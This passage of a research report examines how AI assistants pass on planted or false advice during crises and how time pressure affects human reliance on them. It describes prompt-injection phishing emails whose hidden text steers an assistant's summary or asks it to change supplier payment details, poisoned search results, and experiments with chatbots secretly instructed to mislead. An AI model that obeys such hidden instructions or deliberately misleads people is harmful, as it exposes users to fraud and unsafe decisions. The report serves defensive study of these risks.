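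The NPR test also included ordinary search. Assistants left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Google objected that the test questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. The figures therefore may not reflect everyday error rates, but a rare question can become common within minutes during a crisis.

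These audits probably understate the problem in the first hours of a crisis, because the testers started with claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, and by then corrections were often online for an assistant to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that in his own work he had found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

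### False beliefs and harmful advice

Most of the false claims in these tests concern who did what in a war. Believing them may change someone's politics but seldom changes what they do in the next hour. But acting on false advice about where to evacuate, whom to call or where to send money can cause immediate harm.

The closest case came on the evening of 29 July 2025, when an earthquake off Russia set off tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Grok repeatedly told users that Hawaii's warning was over while it was still in force, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). Social media users reported similar problems with Google's AI Overviews. The official notice, Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025), is dated 30 July. A resident who believed Grok could have returned to the shore too early, though nobody is known to have done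 so because of Grok or AI Overviews.

Nothing suggests that planted content caused this error. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes fake videos of the tsunami that were spreading at the time, but they showed enormous waves hitting the coast. Those videos would have exaggerated the danger, which Grok's answer understated.

Official assistants can also fail because of design faults, without any attacker. CalMatters' *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) describes journalists' tests of the chatbot run by Cal Fire, the state's fire agency. The chatbot listed what to pack when they asked about an "evacuation kit", but not when they asked about a "go bag", which is the same thing.

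None of these audits or incident reports documents planted content leading an assistant to give a false evacuation route, emergency number or donation address during a public crisis. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the audits covered news claims and not shelters, hotlines or charities. The false airline numbers show that scammers can already get a phone number into an assistant's answers.

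Donations are probably an easier target than evacuation routes. An evacuation order is local and may change within hours, which leaves little time for a planted page to reach an assistant. Appeals for money can continue for weeks after a disaster, longer than the 25 days that Guerra and colleagues' pages had been online. Scammers also earn money each time a fake appeal succeeds, whereas a false route earns them nothing.

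## Does time pressure make people rely more on an assistant?

Most of the attack studies described so far don't test whether people believe the assistant. Psychologists have studied that question with other machines for decades, in research on automation bias, and some have tested whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, as when an engineer installs a fix that an attacker planted. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a break-in that the assistant's summary left out.

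### Cockpits and a smoke-filled hallway

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control. Companies automate a process because the machine outperforms people, then ask a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The supervisor gets little practice, so she loses the skills she needs to take over. If the machine also decides faster than she can, or uses more information, she can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. An engineer who reads a short summary of an hour of logs is in much the same position.

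Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) uses "misuse" for relying on a machine too much and "disuse" for neglecting one that would have helped. Ignoring an alarm after too many false ones is an example of disuse. Disuse matters in an emergency too, since a responder who ignores a good assistant may give an intruder more time.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors of automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students performed a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong. The experiment did not compare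 hurried and unhurried students.

The best-known experiment with an apparent emergency is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot guided each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room, taking detours with half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those it had just led on detours. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

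Robinette and colleagues expected people to stop following a robot that had already failed, as participants in their earlier computer simulations had. The researchers suggested that people may have followed it because it seemed like an authority figure in an emergency. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so following it was a fairly natural choice. The experiment had no group that made the same choice calmly, so we can't tell how much the urgency contributed.

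### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared hurried and unhurried people in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, which took logic but no medical knowledge. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Hurried participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, which they could overrun.

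In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, with half a point for the second-best medicine.

| Measure | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy with AI advice shown at the start | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice, shown at the start | 41% | 59% |
| Followed such advice, shown after the person's own answer | 36% | 44% |

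When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, time pressure made people considerably more likely to follow it when it was poor. But their accuracy hardly fell, while people without AI did much worse. The advice was usually good, and following it saved time.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a smaller effect. The 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, and their rate of following poor advice rose only from 51% to 56% under time pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits after it was removed. If responders behave the same way, a team used to hurrying may check an assistant's advice too little even on a quiet day.

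### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that experts also relied on AI somewhat more when hurried. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

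The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's estimate moved towards the AI's:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

Reliance is 0 for someone who keeps the initial estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and she settles on 30%, her reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. If the countdown had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017). The rise is small in practice and would move the final estimate in the example above from 29.6% to 30.8%.

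The measure also counts some inconsistency as reliance. A pathologist who ignored the AI but gave a different estimate two weeks later would seem to have relied on it a little. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, so part of the increase in measured reliance may be noise.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for a type of genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The mistakes made under the countdown were larger, off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, but 19 cases in each group are too few to establish that difference.

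Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, report almost the same increase in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55. The participants' ages, genders and years of experience match exactly, as do the images and the design. Both papers therefore almost certainly describe the same experiment, and the 2024 result is not independent confirmation. Its p-value is smaller (0.005) partly because it comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase.

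That paper also reports that experts gave more weight to the AI when its advice matched their own mistaken estimate, and that this preference appeared weaker under time pressure. An expert's disagreement with planted advice may therefore protect her less when she is in a hurry.

Differences between people can affect reliance as much as time pressure does. In the 2026 analysis, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, such as from under five years to between five and ten, which is the same size as the countdown's effect. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, the people who followed poor advice most in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well. An attacker's chances may therefore depend on who is on call.

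### Programmers with one hour

Programming is closer to an engineer's work during an outage. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. They recorded the steps each developer took, then had a language model estimate how many steps the same work would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those estimated steps that the developer saved, so a developer who took 100 steps for work that would have needed 150 scores 0.33.

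Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours. The one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in 26% of their recorded interactions, compared with 12% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study's purpose was to test the new score. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure raises reliance, and treated the higher score as a sign that the score worked. The more familiar measures, such as the share of AI-written code in the final program, showed no statistically significant difference. People with an hour for a large job also have good reason to hand over more of it, and their doing so is little evidence of whether they would accept a harmful suggestion.

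### When hurried people rely less

Other experiments found that time pressure did not increase reliance, or that it reduced it. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues contrast Rice and colleagues (2008), who found more dependence on automation under time limits, with Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less.

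In an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), 56 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, and then saw a facial recognition system's answer. They often followed the system when it was wrong. The time limit had no significant overall effect on their accuracy, although with less time they were worse at recognising when the photographs showed different people. A later journal article by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) is titled *Time pressure increases automation reliance in a face matching task*, so this research may also point to an increase in reliance.

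Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision could explain some of the disagreement. People tend to start from the first answer they have and adjust it, which psychologists call anchoring. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner. They would therefore stay close to the AI's advice if they saw it first, or to their own decision if they had already made one. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this account, since time pressure had its largest effect on people who saw the advice at the start. But no experiment described here was designed to test the account across all these tasks.

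An on-call engineer who wakes to an alert and asks the assistant what is wrong gets its advice before forming their own judgment. So does a traveller who searches for an airline's phone number.

### More reliance and worse reliance

Greater reliance can improve decisions. Suppose a person follows the AI in a share *f* of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the AI's accuracy is A and her own is U, then

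accuracy = f × A + (1 − f) × U

In the alien puzzles, the AI alone would have scored 0.70. Unaided people scored 0.66 without a timer and 0.51 with one. Following the AI in another 10% of cases would add only 0.004 to the score of a person without a timer, but 0.019 to the score of a person with one. It makes sense for people to rely more on the AI when time pressure worsens their own judgement.

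Worse reliance means a person has become less able to tell good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith (2024) found signs of this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Each worker answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

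For some reviews, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Under this deadline, they were worse at using correct advice to fix their mistakes and at keeping correct answers when the AI was wrong. The decline was clearest among workers who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could produce a plausible reason for either verdict. The limit was not tight, since workers took about 20 seconds on average with the deadline and only about 30 without it.

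Haduong and Smith think the time limit made people rely on the AI, and one worker wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". But if people had just followed the AI more often, they would have corrected more of their own mistakes when it was right. They corrected fewer, so the result looks more like poorer judgement than greater trust.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot, which sometimes had secret instructions to answer wrongly. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The second experiment added time pressure. A correct chatbot reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the deadline, while a faulty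 one still lowered accuracy.

An attacker can reverse the benefit by choosing the cases in which the advice is wrong. On a question he controls, A is zero, so following the assistant in another tenth of cases lowers the hurried puzzle-solver's accuracy by 0.051 instead of raising it by 0.019. Following the advice would be worse on average than her own hurried judgement only if he corrupted more than a quarter of all the advice (0.70 × 0.73 ≈ 0.51).

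That average is reassuring only if all mistakes do equal harm. If, to use invented figures, each good answer saves a company ten minutes and each planted repair sets it back a week, following the assistant without checking loses time overall once more than about one answer in 1,000 is planted. An attacker who starts the emergency can also concentrate false advice in the hours when people are hurrying, so the assistant's good record from quiet weeks would not show how reliable it is during the emergency.

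In the chance-of-harm calculation, time pressure changes the probability that the engineer believes planted advice. If the engineer in the online shop believed it as often as the puzzle-solvers followed poor advice, the chance of harm per attempt would be 4.1% when she had time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.41 × 0.5) and 5.9% when she did not (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.59 × 0.5). The puzzle rates may not apply to outages, but the example suggests that the already high belief rate in calm conditions could matter more than the increase from hurrying.

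### How closely the laboratory resembles an incident

The time limits in these experiments were mostly seconds long. Responders to real incidents usually have minutes or hours, though some intruders move in less than a minute. A responder who has 20 minutes can open the original log or call a colleague, which participants couldn't do in the puzzles. She may also be tired and handling several alerts at once. Rosbach and colleagues caution that even in pathology, pressure normally comes from the number of cases waiting, and that a countdown may not reproduce that pressure.

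The decisions differ too, because a pathologist can move partway towards an AI's estimate, while an engineer either installs a program or doesn't. Participants had only tumour images or alien symptoms to examine, whereas a responder has to decide where to look, often with the assistant's help. In the main puzzle and pathology experiments, the AI's errors were accidental or set at random, and nobody had written its advice to persuade.

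Stakes are another difference, and high stakes may counteract the effect of a deadline. When Haduong and Smith's workers stood to lose money for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, though they were hardly more accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice much less often, and were right more often when they had it. A serious incident combines high stakes with a deadline, but Haduong and Smith tested the two separately. A responder might slow down and check because she fears making the outage worse, or she might hurry because she fears the delay more.

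## Do people notice when an assistant gives corrupted advice?

An attacker picks advice that will do damage and that people are likely to accept, so people might be better or worse at catching it than at catching the accidental errors in the time-pressure experiments.

Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998) examined the problem of corrupted computer advice for the US Air Force in *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*. In "aided adversarial" decisions, a person relies on a computer while facing an opponent who has a reason to tamper with what it reports. An engineer who asks an AI assistant about an outage caused by an intruder is in the same position.

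### A chatbot that turned hostile

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested corrupted security advice directly, but on only 15 people, who knew Windows but did not work in cybersecurity. The researchers told participants that they would be trying out a new security chatbot, and that an employer had sent them a laptop that had not been set up. Each participant had to choose a password, configure the firewall, set up antivirus software, decide whether to encrypt the drive, and set the automatic screen lock.

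The chatbot ran on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model. The researchers had trained one to give sound advice and the other to give bad advice with plausible reasons. The sound version helped with the first three tasks, then the hostile version replaced it without announcement. The order of the tasks varied, so six people received bad advice on each task.

Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 corrupted tasks using the bad advice, but eight people following it twice and four following it once would make 20. Unfinished tasks may explain part of the gap. One participant left the drive unencrypted, as the chatbot had advised, but said he had not finished the task.

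People followed the bad advice in between half and two-thirds of the tasks, slightly more often than the 50% belief rate invented for the online shop. But with so few participants, the true share of people who would follow all of it could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot's instructions were. Lit and colleagues sorted 28 of the 30 responses to bad advice into trust and distrust:

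| Task | Bad advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run more than one antivirus program at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open the computer to certain incoming connections | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Switch it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Familiarity with the topic explains much of the pattern. People did not need technical knowledge to see why an unlocked screen is risky. Running several antivirus programs is also a mistake, but it sounds sensible because a second program might catch what the first missed. One participant rejected the antivirus advice because it contradicted what she had always heard, but then accepted the bad firewall advice, explaining, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions".

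One exception was the chatbot's claim that long passwords were outdated. Lit and colleagues had expected people to catch this easily, but some chose short passwords or used names, perhaps because they were used to password rules changing and took this for another change.

Most participants who distrusted the chatbot still followed at least one piece of its bad advice. One participant doubted the password advice because the chatbot gave no good reason for it, but still made a password from the names of a friend and a pet. People's stated trust in an assistant is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will follow its advice.

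Participants also judged the advice by whether the directions worked. The hostile chatbot was usually right about where to find a setting in Windows. One man's trust rose after it told him to disable the screen lock, apparently because the setting was where it had said. Another participant lost all trust in it after looking for a firewall setting in the wrong program. Accurate directions lent credibility to bad advice, much as correct system details did to planted diagnoses in the outage experiments.

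The participants had no internet access, so they had little chance to check the advice. The written tasks also told them to act on it, and one participant said, "I trust it because I was told to use it". These conditions probably raised compliance. But a real attacker would probably suggest something plausible, such as installing a second antivirus program, rather than a three-letter password. The hostile model also gave bad advice throughout two tasks, whereas planted text may corrupt a single answer, leaving fewer signs that something is wrong. The study set no deadline, so it did not test the effect of time pressure.

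### What people learn without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant by seeing it fail. In the third, 420 American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. About half then discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The others received only a one-line recommendation.

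The assistant argued for either the correct answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. In both cases, it argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the share of students in the conversation groups who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question. Each group had about 50 students.

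| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, because the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Feedback taught students to resist an assistant that had misled them, but it also made them more vulnerable to one that had been right until then. An attacker who plants text for a normally reliable assistant benefits from that assistant's record.

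People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had been least confident about, and the assistant argued against the student's answer whether or not that answer was correct. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded 89% of students after giving four wrong answers and 90% after giving four right ones. In a version with feedback, it still persuaded 61% after four wrong answers. An engineer facing an unfamiliar fault is probably more like these students than the confident ones.

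The students noticed some individual errors. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when students without feedback disagreed with the assistant, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. On the fifth question, they still gave as much credence to a misleading assistant as to a helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer without concluding that the assistant is unreliable.

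Even people who recognised that the assistant was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, students who had learned that it was always wrong rated two explanations almost equally on a seven-point scale, giving 5.7 to honest error and 5.9 to deliberate instruction to mislead, although only the second was true. A responder who cannot tell the two apart might discard one bad answer and carry on without looking for the person who planted it.

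Explaining an answer also made it more persuasive. In the third experiment, a one-line recommendation persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. In the fourth, GPT-5 brought people to its assigned answer in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human volunteers. Those volunteers often knew little about the question, so an experienced scammer might do better.

These students had no money or working system at stake and were told not to look anything up. The results therefore show how well people can judge an assistant from its answers alone. A responder who can check the original evidence has an advantage over these students.

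### Why an incident gives late feedback

The students with feedback learned the correct answer right after each conversation. A security analyst who wrongly closes an alert may hear nothing for weeks, because an undetected intruder, like a harmless alert, triggers no further alerts. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder stayed hidden for 14 days. By then, the analyst may have closed hundreds of other tickets and have no reason to connect the break-in with one reassuring summary.

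A harmful repair can even appear to work, because an attacker who faked an outage can end it once the company has installed what he wanted. Similarly, a caller to a fake support line may get helpful answers and notice the fraud only when the charges appear.

A team will probably learn that its assistant raises false alarms before it learns that the assistant misses attacks, because someone usually investigates a false alarm and finds nothing. Meanwhile, the team keeps seeing in routine work that most of the assistant's answers are correct, which puts it in much the same position as the students who switched to a wrong answer 67% of the time.

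One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that if an analyst trusts a wrong answer and a breach slips through, "you don't get a second chance to patch the mistake."

### How security staff check

The SOC practitioners in these interviews, held from January 2025 to April 2026, rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above invented facts and data leaks. Most attributed it to human factors, citing time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and the persuasiveness of a coherent explanation. Some also thought that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI.

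Most practitioners wanted a person to verify the model's output before it took effect, and one said that experienced colleagues checked it by hand. A few admitted that they did not always check. A SOC manager expected checking to fade as people saw the tool work well, first in daily life and then in security work, and eventually skipped the review because that was easier. These accounts show that practitioners value checking, but not how often they do it. Thurner and colleagues caution that interviewees may have overstated how thoroughly they validate the output.

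One engineer argued that over-reliance would not matter if the models were good enough to make no errors. That might eventually be true for accidental mistakes. But if an attacker has planted a false statement in the source material, a model can summarise that material accurately and still pass the statement on, and a long run of correct answers makes people less likely to question what the model tells them.

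Records of actual work are better evidence of how people check an assistant's output. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues first gave analysts their agent's lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Use of the agent rose from 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, although the researchers had also revised its standard instructions by then.

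The analysts had good reason to want screenshots, because the language model could have invented a result in the text it wrote, whereas separate software captured the image from the source. But a screenshot proves only that the page contained those words, which an intruder may have planted in a genuine log.

Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and asked for raw evidence six times. They may still have checked the other tickets, because they could read the evidence without typing anything. One analyst asked where a suspicious internet address had come from, and learned that the agent had made it up. Nothing in the report had distinguished that address from the real findings.

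Analysts mostly corrected the agent toward benign. In seven tickets, the agent judged the activity malicious and the analyst judged it benign, and the reverse never happened. When the agent was uncertain, analysts closed 26 of 40 tickets as benign. Banstola and colleagues' counts also imply that analysts agreed with the agent on all 38 tickets it had judged benign.

Those 38 judgements may all have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so we can't tell from the records whether the analysts agreed after careful checking or missed an attack. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The observations do show that these analysts would overrule an alarm, but they provide little evidence about whether the analysts would catch a false all-clear, which is what an intruder would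 usually want the agent to report.

The analysts were also a favourable group to test. The SOC's managers gave access only to experienced staff, partly so that they would catch errors, and the agent had no official approval, which probably encouraged caution. Yet by the final weeks, one analyst said of the agent, "I don't work tickets without the Companion".

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. Banstola and colleagues report that summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the analysts had less work and the summaries were more consistent and easier to read. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes from the study that the models needed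 to work with people to produce effective results.

This supports having analysts help write summaries, but it doesn't show that they would catch a planted omission. The model's errors in those incidents were accidental. In the log experiments, the most successful planted text made a model leave out the attack, and an omission like that is hard to spot in a finished summary.

### Does expertise protect people?

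Expertise helps most when it covers the exact point in dispute. Lit's participant who had learned that people should use only one antivirus program rejected the advice to install several. The university analysts had a similar advantage. Fifteen of the uncertain tickets they closed as benign came from the same alert for a type of connection that students often set up on their own devices. The agent could not use its tools to find out that these connections were normal at the university.

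General expertise may help less. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about professionals. Bono's trial gives more direct evidence. Analysts judging suspicious emails missed more threats when an agent had wrongly cleared the emails than when they worked without AI.

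Confidence in a correct answer protected people better than self-rated expertise did. Across all four experiments, a student who was 50% confident in a correct answer had about an 82% chance of giving it up after talking to the assistant. At 90% confidence, the chance was about 60%. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade. But relying on confidence instead of checking is risky, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

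Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others considered models most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the people who gain the most from an assistant are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. Senior staff can be in the same position, because they also ask for help with systems they don't know, such as the wireless controller whose log one interviewee couldn't read. An attacker who can choose which system appears to fail could pick one that few people in the company understand.

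### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines trained responders, a real deadline and advice that an attacker has planted. Lit's participants received hostile advice but had no security training and no deadline. The pathologists who worked against a countdown were experts, but nobody had designed the AI's errors to deceive them. Bono gave analysts planted wrong verdicts on individual emails, a much narrower task than investigating a break-in or restoring a service. Companies or armed forces may have run tests closer to these combined conditions in private exercises.

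Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill part of the gap. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The researchers would vary whether the model gave reasons, sources or a level of confidence. Adding planted text to some alerts would make the experiment a test of social engineering.

A useful study would let responders open the original logs and call colleagues, which laboratory participants usually could not do. It would record whether responders acted on the planted advice, what they checked first, and whether they realised that someone had tampered with the evidence. It would also need cases with sound advice, because a responder who rejects all advice would never fall for an attack but would lose the assistant's benefits.

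Recruiting enough participants is a practical obstacle. If a deadline raised the share of responders who follow planted advice from 41% to 59%, as it did for poor advice in the alien puzzles, researchers would need nearly 120 responders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kramer and colleagues had 18 analysts in total, and the university study had six. Microsoft's trials recruited 147 professionals and 167 analysts, so a large company could probably find enough.

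Testing each responder on several cases of planted advice would reduce the number of responders needed, but anyone who caught the first case would be on guard for the rest. In a real incident, the attacker may need only the first piece of planted advice to work.

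## How common are these attacks, and what does the assistant add?

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Arntz (2026) explains the finding for the antivirus company Malwarebytes in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*. In one email, the recipient saw a locked attachment and its password, while an assistant processing the message also received hidden instructions on how to summarise it. These instructions could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so a person who had ignored it would see it again in an inbox summary. Hidden text in another email told the assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

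Criminals are trying the method that Figueroa demonstrated on Gemini in 2025. Arntz describes a possible harm, in which an employee sends money to an attacker. Whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how each email tool prepares messages.

### Attempts, successes and losses

Most of the published evidence from 2026 shows only that attackers tried, not that an assistant obeyed them or that anyone lost money. On 22 October, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, saw an invoice fraud that contained invisible instructions for assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the senders posed as founders or chief executives of the companies they targeted. They wanted financial controllers to pay invoices of about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

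The expiring discount put pressure on the person, and the fraud could have worked without an assistant. Hidden text takes a sender almost no effort to add, so its presence is weak evidence that it works. But criminals seem to expect some benefit from the method, since Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools for it by August.

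The evidence of harm from planted web content is better. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reports that travellers have lost thousands of dollars to false call-centre numbers. The closest thing to a rate is Netcraft's finding that 1.7% of login answers contained a malicious link.

| Who found it | What they found | What it establishes | Finder's business |
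|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, October 2026 | Emails with hidden instructions for assistants | Attempts | Email security |
| Sublime Security, October 2026 | Invoice fraud with hidden instructions | Attempts | Email security |
| Netcraft, 2026 | Malicious links in assistants' answers | False advice reached the answers in a test | Finding and removing fake sites |
| Huntress, December 2025 | A customer ran a harmful command from a prepared chat | A successful attack, with no confirmed financial loss | Security monitoring |
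| Couch-Friedman, October 2026 | False call-centre numbers in Google's AI results | Financial losses | Consumer journalism |

The four companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they may make the attacks seem more common than they are, though this is little reason to doubt that the attacks exist. Ordinary phishing is certainly common. One campaign targeted more than 35,000 people in over 13,000 organisations between 14 and 16 April 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

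Some attacks that seem to involve assistants are also ordinary phishing. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign whose senders called themselves "ChatGPT" and asked people to update their payment details, but no assistant passed on the message. The campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Criminals were exploiting emergencies well before assistants became common. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many computers kept crashing on restart and could not receive the correction. Technicians often had to reset them by hand, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says latest outage was caused by cyber attack*, which covers an unrelated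 outage later that month.

Thousands of administrators needed the same repair, and the legitimate fix was slow. CrowdStrike warned that criminals were posing as its support staff in emails and phone calls, and selling programs that supposedly automated the recovery. Others posed as independent researchers, claimed to have evidence of a cyberattack and offered advice on fixing it.

Some of the false repairs contained malicious software. IBM's *The cyberattack cycle* describes a fake update that attackers promoted to customers of the bank BBVA through a phishing site. The update installed Remcos, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Another file imitated Microsoft's recovery instructions and stole passwords saved in web browsers.

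On the day of the outage, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that it had seen criminals using the incident for phishing, and told people to follow instructions only from legitimate sources. Australia's cyber security agency warned of malicious websites and unofficial code presented as help with recovery. These warnings show that criminals offered false help within hours or days, but not how many administrators accepted it.

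None of these methods needed an assistant. In the first hours, an assistant might have been a poor way to spread them, because AI companies' crawlers were slow to find Guerra and colleagues' new pages. A fake support site set up on the morning of the outage could reach people immediately through an email or an advertisement.

### Six days in November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American systems failed. Microsoft 365, which many companies use for email and documents, was disrupted for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). On 13 November, a telecommunications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide for more than four hours. The agency reported 12,462 cancellations that day, and airlines were still cancelling flights two days later, according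 to Cartwright's *FAA Ground Stop* (2026).

A software bug at JPMorgan Chase also delayed online banking at several major banks, and the National Security Agency's classified network went offline. Officials tied none of these failures to hackers, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026).

Criminals exploited at least one outage, Microsoft's. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes emails sent to organisations in several industries worldwide. The emails imitated Microsoft's service notices and included the outage's real incident number, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Microsoft 365 Outage Notices Target User Logins* (2026). Some said Microsoft would delete recipients' delayed email within 24 hours unless they clicked a link.

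Anyone who looked up the number would have found a genuine incident. An assistant could have made the same mistake as a hurried reader by correctly confirming the number and so making the rest of the notice seem genuine, but there is no evidence that this happened.

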